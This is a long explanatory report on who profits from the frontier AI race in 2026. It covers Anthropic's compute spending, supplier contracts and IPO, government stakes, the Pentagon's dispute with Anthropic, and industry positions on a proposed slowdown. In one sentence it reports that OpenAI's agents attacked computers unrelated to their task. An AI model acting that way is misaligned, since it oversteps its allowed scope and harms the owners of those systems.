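Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing bill on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. At least 66 percent went on training, research and its own use of Claude. In its February 2026 financial plan, OpenAI forecast a similar share, two thirds, for training.

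The 66 percent figure overstates how much computing a training limit would affect, because it includes Anthropic's engineers using Claude to write software. It also includes safety research, which a sensible agreement would exempt. But that exemption would help suppliers little, since Anthropic said safety took up 6 percent of its research computing in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

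Nvidia reports its data-centre sales by type of customer rather than by how the chips are used, so no comparable split exists for it. Customers may not know in advance how they will use their chips, because the same chip can train a model one week and serve users the next. Anthropic told investors that it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

An agreement that limited only training would cost Nvidia much less than a halt to all AI sales, which would cost it $107.6 billion a quarter. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that frontier laboratories account for half of Nvidia's data-centre sales and use two thirds of their chips for training, and that an agreement cuts training by half. Nvidia would lose a sixth of its data-centre sales, or about $18 billion a quarter, which is roughly how much those sales grew in the latest three months. If laboratories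 accounted for only a quarter of the sales, the loss would be about $9 billion.

Anthropic could probably have switched some of its training chips to serving customers immediately, since it said in its prospectus that customer demand "exceeds available compute". But it would not keep buying chips at the same rate just to serve customers unless demand grew enough to use them.

### Who is left with the bill

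By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the company may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price. The table shows the largest contracts for which Tom's Hardware found a stated amount.

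| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years from each delivery | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | From early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
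| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Anthropic would owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments even if it left the chips idle. An agreement to train less could therefore cost Anthropic more than it cost them in the short run. The suppliers would lose later, when they tried to sell the next round of capacity.

SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, competes with Anthropic but also rents it Nvidia chips, for about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are delivered. Anthropic can cancel after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If a safety agreement reduced training, this would be one of the easiest bills for Anthropic to cut, and SpaceXAI would lose the income. SpaceXAI may therefore have a stronger interest in Anthropic's expansion than a direct rival normally would.

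Anthropic could afford to wait out a slowdown for some time. Its commitments require it to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, about as much as it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. But the payments will rise as suppliers deliver more capacity, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing.

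### Suppliers that own their customers

The Tech Portal reports that the share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. All six sell chips or computing power, or make chips for companies that do. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

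Google's stake in Anthropic is large enough to affect how Google sees a limit on training. Suppose an agreement eventually cost Google $10 billion of profit on sales to Anthropic, but raised Anthropic's value by 10 percent because Anthropic no longer had to spend so much. Google would gain at least $10 billion on its shares, so it would at least break even. Nvidia, which invested up to $10 billion, would gain at most about $1 billion from the same rise if its shares were worth what it paid for them.

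Suppliers that own Anthropic shares can't use them to direct the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. A supplier that wanted Anthropic to train more would have to persuade these people or offer better terms.

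When AI companies borrow, people who own no shares in them also gain a stake in their success. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, while its customers mostly pay for what they use, and that the company warned slower growth could lead to defaults under its financing agreements. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected: share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay their debts, and suppliers would not receive the revenue customers had promised them.

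Lenders and shareholders usually want different things. A lender is repaid the same amount whether Anthropic wins the race or merely survives, so it gains little from a breakthrough and loses a lot from a bankruptcy. It might welcome a limit on training that saved a laboratory money, but it would have good reason to oppose the same limit if its loan paid for a half-built data centre that depended on new training.

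### Employees and small investors

Many of Anthropic's employees own shares, but most can't sell much yet. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most existing holders can't sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders can't for up to a year. If governments or laboratories negotiate a slowdown in early 2027, many of the people who would have to carry it out will own shares they can't yet sell, and the slowdown could lower the price of those shares.

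Employees won't necessarily oppose a slowdown. Someone who already has several million dollars may care more about avoiding a disaster than about making another million, and these employees chose to join a company that often talks about the dangers of AI. But since the listing, they can check the value of their shares every day, and a slowdown could reduce it.

Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for ordinary investors. At the offer price, those shares would be worth up to about $16 billion. Many more people own AI shares through pension and index funds. The New Republic reports that AI companies produced nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, during 2026. If a politician supported a limit on AI, voters could blame that limit for a fall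 in their retirement savings, even if they had never chosen to invest in AI.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic warned investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It had already taken that risk once, when it put off training a new model for more than a month to improve its security, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models and other intellectual property from theft. The delay shows that Anthropic will take some commercial risk for security, but a company that cared only about profit might also wait a month to keep its most valuable product from being stolen.

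The prospectus also says that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt them. An agreement that also bound those competitors would remove this disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and wants the whole industry to do it.

On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded more willing to act alone. He wrote that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for as long as safety required and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would delay a model it thought was unsafe but wouldn't hold back a safe one while its rivals continued.

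AI companies could also lose money by refusing all safety rules. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An AI company might therefore support a modest agreement now to avoid a much harsher law later. Nvidia has a similar reason to want accidents prevented, since a harsh law could reduce its sales.

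These warnings show how Anthropic could lose money from a slowdown or regulation, but not how likely that is. Companies list everything that might go wrong because investors can sue them for leaving something out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, who notes that long lists of risks are common.

OpenAI was still a private company in December and has not published a prospectus. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 and see how investors receive Anthropic before going public. Until OpenAI files publicly, outsiders have to rely on leaked forecasts to judge how much a limit on training would cost it.

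### What share prices can show

If investors thought a slowdown would hurt Nvidia, its shares should have fallen when a slowdown became more likely. Amodei published his call for one on Saturday, 12 September 2026, so American share prices could first respond on Monday. An event study would compare the change in Nvidia's share price that day with the change in the whole market, to remove the effect of other news.

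Even a good event study could miss a large financial stake. Suppose investors think that a binding limit on training would cut Nvidia's value by 20 percent, and Amodei's essay leads them to raise their estimate of the chance of such a limit from 5 percent to 10 percent. The shares should fall by only 1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. If investors thought that the essay had no effect on the chance of a limit, the shares wouldn't move at all, however much a limit would cost the company.

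The essay was also partly foreseeable. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026). Investors who took that proposal seriously would have adjusted their valuations then.

Anthropic's valuation fell during the autumn, and slower growth explains the fall better than Amodei's essay calling for pacing does. People were discussing a value of $2 trillion in mid-August and were still doing so in early October, three weeks after he published the essay. Investors then learned that Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply in the third quarter, and by late October the figure was about $1.5 trillion. These estimates were made before the shares traded, so they are weaker evidence than market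 prices.

According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to their lowest in seven months. Buyers were willing to invest in a company whose chief executive wanted to slow the industry down, but the share price doesn't show why. They may have thought a slowdown would help Anthropic by protecting its lead, or that it wouldn't happen.

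A fall in the price of AI shares would be equally hard to interpret. A warning about dangerous AI leads investors to expect more regulation, but also more accidents and lawsuits, and any of these could lower a company's value. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations about a company's profits, so they don't show why its executives hold their views.

### Earning from AI without needing a race

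The earnings counted so far in this section come from AI in general, and only some of them depend on the rivalry between laboratories. A laboratory with no competitors would still need chips, memory and electricity to serve its customers, and it would still train some new models to attract more of them. Only the extra spending that rivals force on each other, as in the contest model, would disappear, and nobody knows how large that part is.

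The spending is a burden for Anthropic as well as an investment. In the first half of 2026, the company kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partner fees. It still made an operating loss of $693 million, mainly because of research computing. If an agreement had halved the $5.93 billion it spent on training, research and internal use without Anthropic losing any customers, it would have made a profit of about $2.3 billion instead. However, its contracts would have prevented it from saving all of that money immediately.

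Competition also brings prices down. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI made much larger cuts in July. Businesses that buy AI also benefit from continued competition, because they get better models for less money. They would pay more if an agreement weakened competition, but they are rarely mentioned in arguments about who profits from the race.

Lower prices don't necessarily hurt the suppliers. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told Yeni Şafak that total spending on AI would not shrink even after a 90 percent price cut, as long as usage kept growing at its current pace. If he is right, suppliers could do well under a limit on training that didn't affect the growth in usage.

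That growth may not last. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments, and warns that demand for its products could be nearing saturation. Suppliers would then lose income even if the laboratories competed just as hard. Investors were already worried about this in November, when *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that the rise in AI shares had lost momentum because of heavy capital spending and weaker demand.

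## What do governments gain from the AI race?

A government rarely has a single stake in the AI race, because its leaders and agencies want different things from it. A president wants the economy to grow before the next election. A defence ministry wants better weapons and the budget to buy them, while a state governor wants construction jobs and tax revenue. A limit on AI training could seriously set back one of these goals while barely affecting another.

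### Growth and the stock market

Economists disagree about how much American growth comes from AI, partly because the national accounts have no separate line for it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade, which matters because much of the hardware is imported. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed 0.73 points after subtracting imports, about a third of the economy's 2.1 percent growth.

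The third quarter looked more like the end of 2025. The government first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. That calculation excludes construction of data centres and power stations, which employs Americans.

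Other estimates range widely. The research firm Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*. Knightley (2026), of the bank ING, attributes about a third of 2026 growth to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts the recent contribution at 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

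Even an accurate figure could overstate what a slowdown would cost. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed notes that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the American economy since 2018. Some AI spending may therefore have replaced other investment, which could recover if companies built fewer data centres.

The larger danger to a president comes from the stock market. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that people made richer by rising share prices are spending more, which is adding about 0.5 percentage points to economic growth this year. He estimates that a 20 percent fall in the S&P 500 would instead subtract about 0.5 points, leaving growth a full point lower. His firm thinks a 10 percent annual fall in AI spending would directly subtract only about 0.1 points. If a limit on AI training frightened investors, the fall in share prices could therefore do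 far more economic damage than the lost spending.

AI companies also make up a large part of the stock market. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that made up almost 49 percent of the index's value in October. His list is broad, since it includes eight utilities.

Investors have already shown they care about political limits on AI. In early November, technology shares had their biggest one-day fall in more than six years, amid fears that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would slow data-centre spending, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). The S&P 500 still ended that week up nearly 8 percent for the year, so a president could survive a fall of that size.

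Axios reports that the Trump administration has largely exempted the parts that data centres need from its broad tariffs, one of its main economic policies, and that AI-related products accounted for 23 percent of American imports in 2025. The exemptions show that the administration values AI investment, but its motive could be economic growth or staying ahead of China.

### Shares in chip companies

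The federal government also owns part of the industry. In August 2025 it bought 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The stake was later worth as much as $61 billion, but had fallen to about $41 billion by October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. By then the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy shares, including 14 in semiconductors.

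A stake in Nvidia would be a much bigger step. Trump has raised the idea, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. He said in a television interview on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take one, but worried that it might expose the government to charges of insider trading. The White House had recently helped reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. The government already takes a cut of some chip sales to China. If it owned 10 percent of Nvidia, its share of the company's latest quarterly profit would have been about $6.5 billion.

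These sums are small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. Even the $32 billion paper gain on Intel would cover less than two days of federal spending, and Intel depends less on frontier training than Nvidia does. The Treasury seems unlikely to oppose a safety agreement in order to protect its Intel shares.

The shares could still influence officials, because a president who boasts about a profitable investment will not want to be blamed for its collapse. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Voters would find it hard to check whether the shares affected a decision. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the holdings appear in no budget document and no watchdog oversees them.

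Public ownership could also make regulation easier. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a Federal Trade Commission official under Joe Biden, who thinks the government's stakes in AI suppliers could give leverage to a future president who "wants to seriously regulate this industry". A government that owned shares in a chipmaker could press it to stop selling to a laboratory that broke an agreement, although the government would lose some money.

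### Jobs, taxes and electricity bills

State and local governments gain most while a data centre is being built. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its legislature's auditors estimated in 2024 that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs there. Most of these came from construction. A typical finished data centre employed about 50 people full time, including contractors.

The tax revenue lasts longer but goes to a few places. The auditors found that data-centre taxes supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities where the industry is most established. A county at the top of that range would suffer badly if its data centres closed, but a limit on training would mainly threaten counties still hoping to attract new ones.

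People elsewhere in the state share the costs without getting much of the tax revenue. The auditors warned that data centres could double Virginia's electricity demand within ten years, and that new power plants and lines could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040, before inflation. This helps explain why data centres have become unpopular even though they bring in money. CBS News reports that, after the midterms, economists expected the Democrats' victories to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, but not to stop construction. Some opponents want to halt construction altogether, and others have more moderate demands.

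A governor's stance on data centres is not a reliable guide to whether they worry about dangerous AI. Cheaper electricity and a larger share of the tax revenue could satisfy many local opponents without making any model safer.

### The Pentagon and its suppliers

The Pentagon spends a lot on AI by military standards, but not by the standards of the AI industry. For the 2026 fiscal year it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, less than Nvidia now earns from data centres in two weeks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is about 1 percent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Specialist contractors such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, depend far more on military budgets.

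Officials often justify AI spending by pointing to China. The Trump administration subtitled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and the plan promises that victory will bring prosperity and national security (Werbach, 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). American officials have also justified restrictions on China by warning that its armed forces could use civilian technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the companies building China's best models have few or no links to its military, but a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that one of those companies, DeepSeek, was helping the military. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, which makes it easier for a ministry to exaggerate the threat when it wants money.

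In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that this would not include fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal decision four days later, on 3 March. The decision allowed the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work.

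Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California rejected one and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, concluding that Hegseth had responded to the failed negotiations rather than to Anthropic's public statements.

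The Washington court also accepted that the Pentagon had a reasonable security concern. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require evidence under this law that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge thought the law did require such evidence. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

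The dispute is good evidence that a government customer will penalise a company for restricting how it uses AI. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, but the Pentagon also restricted what its other contractors could buy. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials warned in an October court filing that companies will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation.

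However, the Pentagon objected to limits on its own use of Claude, not to slower training. A laboratory could agree with its rivals to train more slowly and still let the military do anything lawful with its existing models, and nothing in the dispute shows that the Pentagon would punish it for doing so. Anthropic could also afford the financial penalty, since it raised more than $100 billion in its November share sale while the designation was in force. A smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors might have given in.

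It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon acted to protect soldiers or to show suppliers that it was in charge. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government went on using a version of Claude after declaring it a risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of urgent danger. But an army at war may keep using a tool it distrusts until it has a replacement, and the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The former officials used the race argument against the Pentagon, warning that excluding Anthropic could deprive the United States of advanced AI while it competes with China.

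### China's officials, chip funds and local governments

Chinese leaders seem to want AI mainly for what it can do for the rest of the economy. Werbach reports that Xi Jinping has told his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. A 2025 national plan calls AI both a focus of international competition and an engine of economic development. Werbach thinks the leading Chinese developers care less than American ones about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

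To catch up in chipmaking, China launched the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other investors. The fund's managers and the chipmakers they finance have a stake in continued rivalry with the United States, because American export controls make their work seem indispensable. If Chinese laboratories could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, they would have less need for domestic ones.

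A safety agreement could divide Chinese industry. If the United States relaxed its export controls in return for Chinese limits on training, Alibaba might welcome access to better chips, while Huawei might lose customers for its own chips. Training limits without relaxed export controls would hurt Huawei less, although they would still reduce demand for its chips.

Local governments do much to build China's AI industry. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, cites an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university who described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to make useful products, with support from local and regional governments. The expert also said that AGI was not driving Communist Party policy. This is one person's view, relayed by an advocate of cooperation. Alibaba's plans for superintelligence show that at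 least one large company has bigger ambitions.

Local officials may also hope that a successful AI industry will advance their careers. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion if their provinces had grown faster. But in 2012, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that growth earned officials a higher rank in the party. Officials would want the jobs and tax revenue even if they had no hope of promotion.

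A city can get those from factories that make robots or from companies that adapt existing models for hospitals. Officials in such a city would lose little from a limit on frontier training. They would care more about a broad agreement that slowed the sale of AI products. Such an agreement would also cost American businesses more than a limit on training would.

The Chinese military's gains are the hardest to measure because China does not publish a budget for military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated from purchase records for 2020 that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and the amount is probably far higher now. Chinese officers have the same reason as American ones to stress their rival's progress when they ask for money, but they make their case in private.

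Some Chinese officials gain from safety rules. Developers must register certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China and undergo security assessments, so stricter rules would give that agency more work and influence. Beijing might find an agreement on testing fairly easy to carry out, because its officials already do something similar at home, but allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories would be harder.

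### Countries that deal with both sides

South Korea profits when AI laboratories compete, but hostility between governments hurts it. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. They also make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so Korea earns more when American laboratories spend more.

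But Korea also depends on China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that China bought more than half of Korea's semiconductor exports in 2024. American export controls reduced those sales and threatened the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix own in China. The Korean government obtained waivers that let the factories keep receiving American equipment, but in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. A US–China agreement that relaxed export controls would help Korea, but a cap on training would reduce demand for its memory chips.

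Saudi Arabia has put money into both Chinese and American AI. In 2024 a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, helped finance Zhipu, a Chinese developer of AI models. A year later Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced a deal to buy chips from Nvidia, an American company. The rivalry between the United States and China gives Saudi Arabia some bargaining power, because each country would rather have it as a partner than see it partner with the other.

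Governments can't always deal with both the United States and China. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, after G42 agreed under American pressure to cut ties with Chinese suppliers. Abu Dhabi's technology fund MGX has still invested in competing American companies, OpenAI and xAI, so it can profit whichever of them wins.

Some of these countries could also benefit from a safety agreement. Tran argues that technically capable states with ties to both powers can gain influence by auditing and certifying AI systems when the powers don't trust each other. Singapore would be a natural candidate because it has a good reputation for AI governance and working relationships with both. A treaty that needed neutral inspectors would give it an important role, which it would lose if the treaty collapsed.

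### Fear or gain?

The main alternative explanation is that governments race out of fear. The Cairo Review reports that officials in Washington believe whichever country reaches AGI first could gain a decisive advantage over the other. Nobody knows whether this is true, or how close either country is. The article warns that if one government thought the other was about to succeed, it might attack the data centres involved.

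Fear would explain why governments put up with the problems the race causes. Voters dislike data centres, households worry about their bills, and the models can help criminals and foreign spies break into computers. A president who cared only about popularity might choose a slower build-out. But a government that simply listened to its richest supporters might tolerate the same problems, because the people who gain from AI are often not the ones affected by them.

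Fear also doesn't rule out cooperation. Werbach compares frontier AI to nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union found shared interests despite being enemies. He thinks both China and the United States want to prevent AI systems from acting in ways their creators didn't intend. But he doubts either country would give up AI that finds unknown software flaws, because its spies and soldiers could use it.

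The table shows what would help tell the two explanations apart.

| Observation | If fear drives governments | If gain drives them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can verify a limit on training | They sign it | Those who would lose growth or budgets resist | No such limit is on offer |
| The rival falls far behind | Spending on the race falls | Supporters find new reasons to spend | None in AI |
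| A new government faces the same rival | Policy changes little | Policy follows the new government's supporters | American policy has changed |
| A government chooses which AI to fund | Frontier models and weapons | Local industry and jobs | Mixed in China |

The change in American policy is the most useful evidence available, but it has more than one explanation. Biden and Trump both treated China as the main competitor in AI. Biden tried to delay China's frontier models, while Trump has accepted more trade with Chinese AI companies. Werbach acknowledges that some people attribute the change to commercial interests, but he thinks it also fits a sincere belief that the United States will win by getting the whole world to use its technology. A government that fears China still needs a theory of how to win before it can choose between the two policies, and companies have an obvious reason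 to promote the theory that lets them sell more.

China's spending is just as hard to interpret. It seems to be funding robot factories for economic growth, but its national chip fund could be either a defence against American pressure or a subsidy for a favoured industry. South Korea and Saudi Arabia show more clearly that governments will invest heavily in AI without any prospect of a decisive advantage, although they may fear depending on foreign technology.

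The end of the Cold War is the closest precedent for a rival falling far behind. American military spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by roughly a third between its 1980s peak and the late 1990s, even though contractors and the districts that depended on them wanted it to continue. Much of the budget had evidently depended on fear of the Soviet Union. But the United States still spent far more than any other country, and its arms industry survived by merging, cutting jobs and selling more weapons abroad.

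## Who backed and who opposed a slowdown in 2026?

Employees of the leading laboratories published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, and Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. By late September, leaders at five large companies had backed some kind of slowdown, smaller companies had objected, and four customers had sued over it.

### What the employees asked for

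The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the letter when it came out. They included Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A day later, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in his newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the software developer Simon Willison has since put the number at 1,324.

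The employees who signed wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which the leading companies believed they might soon achieve. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary. The employees weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

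They turned to the government because they thought no company could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that here the players are asking the government to enforce the deal.

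OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he thought pacing was in everyone's interest. Chip suppliers and laboratories trying to catch up had reasons to disagree.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wanted training to continue, but at a pace that gave companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that they were.

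Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier laboratory would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and he asked governments to require it of the others. Second, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with the government's help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

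Suppliers have the most to lose from the second step. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis of the plan, laboratories might agree to limit the computing used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers by itself might have to pass certain safety tests before its developer could take it further.

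A limit on using AI to improve AI would be hard to verify. Amodei's model is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the laboratories could perhaps distinguish the two, but a global agreement would require Chinese laboratories to let them in too. Amodei's condition for a deal with China was that either compliance could be verified or cheating would not be militarily disastrous.

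### How the companies responded

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the plan within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, and Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

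Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If companies did only that, they would keep buying chips to train models they didn't release.

Jensen Huang spoke around the time Amodei repeated his call at a technology conference in San Francisco. Huang said companies must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them, according to a Reuters post of 16 September quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). His rule would apply to each company separately, leaving the others free to keep training. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) described a growing rift in the industry.

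Later in September, NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* asked smaller companies what they thought. It also listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters of a slowdown, but noted that they disagreed on how to bring one about. The table compares what each company said with what we would expect from its financial interest.

| Company | Position in the market | What interest predicts | What it said or did |
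|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At or near the front | Support for a freeze | Called for pacing, 12 September |
| OpenAI | At or near the front, with heavy losses | Support for a freeze, or for limits that bind rivals too | Endorsed the letter in July; agreed with Amodei, 12 September |
| Google DeepMind | Close behind; its parent company sells computing and owns Anthropic shares | Mixed | Hassabis backed a version of the plan, 12 September |
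| Microsoft | Rents computing to laboratories | Some resistance to limits on training | Nadella supported a slowdown, late September |
| SpaceXAI | Trails the leaders; rents chips to Anthropic | Resistance | "Dario is right", 12 September |
| Meta | Trails the leaders | Resistance to a freeze | Employees signed the letter, 28 July; not among the supporters NPR lists |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to nearly everyone | Resistance to any limit on computing | Each company should pause its own unsafe products, mid-September |
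| Cohere | Smaller developer | Resistance to a freeze | Objected, late September |
| Perplexity | AI search company | Resistance to rules that favour the leaders | Urged scepticism, late September |
| Institute of Foundation Models | Open models, about six months behind | Resistance to a freeze | A researcher there objected, late September |

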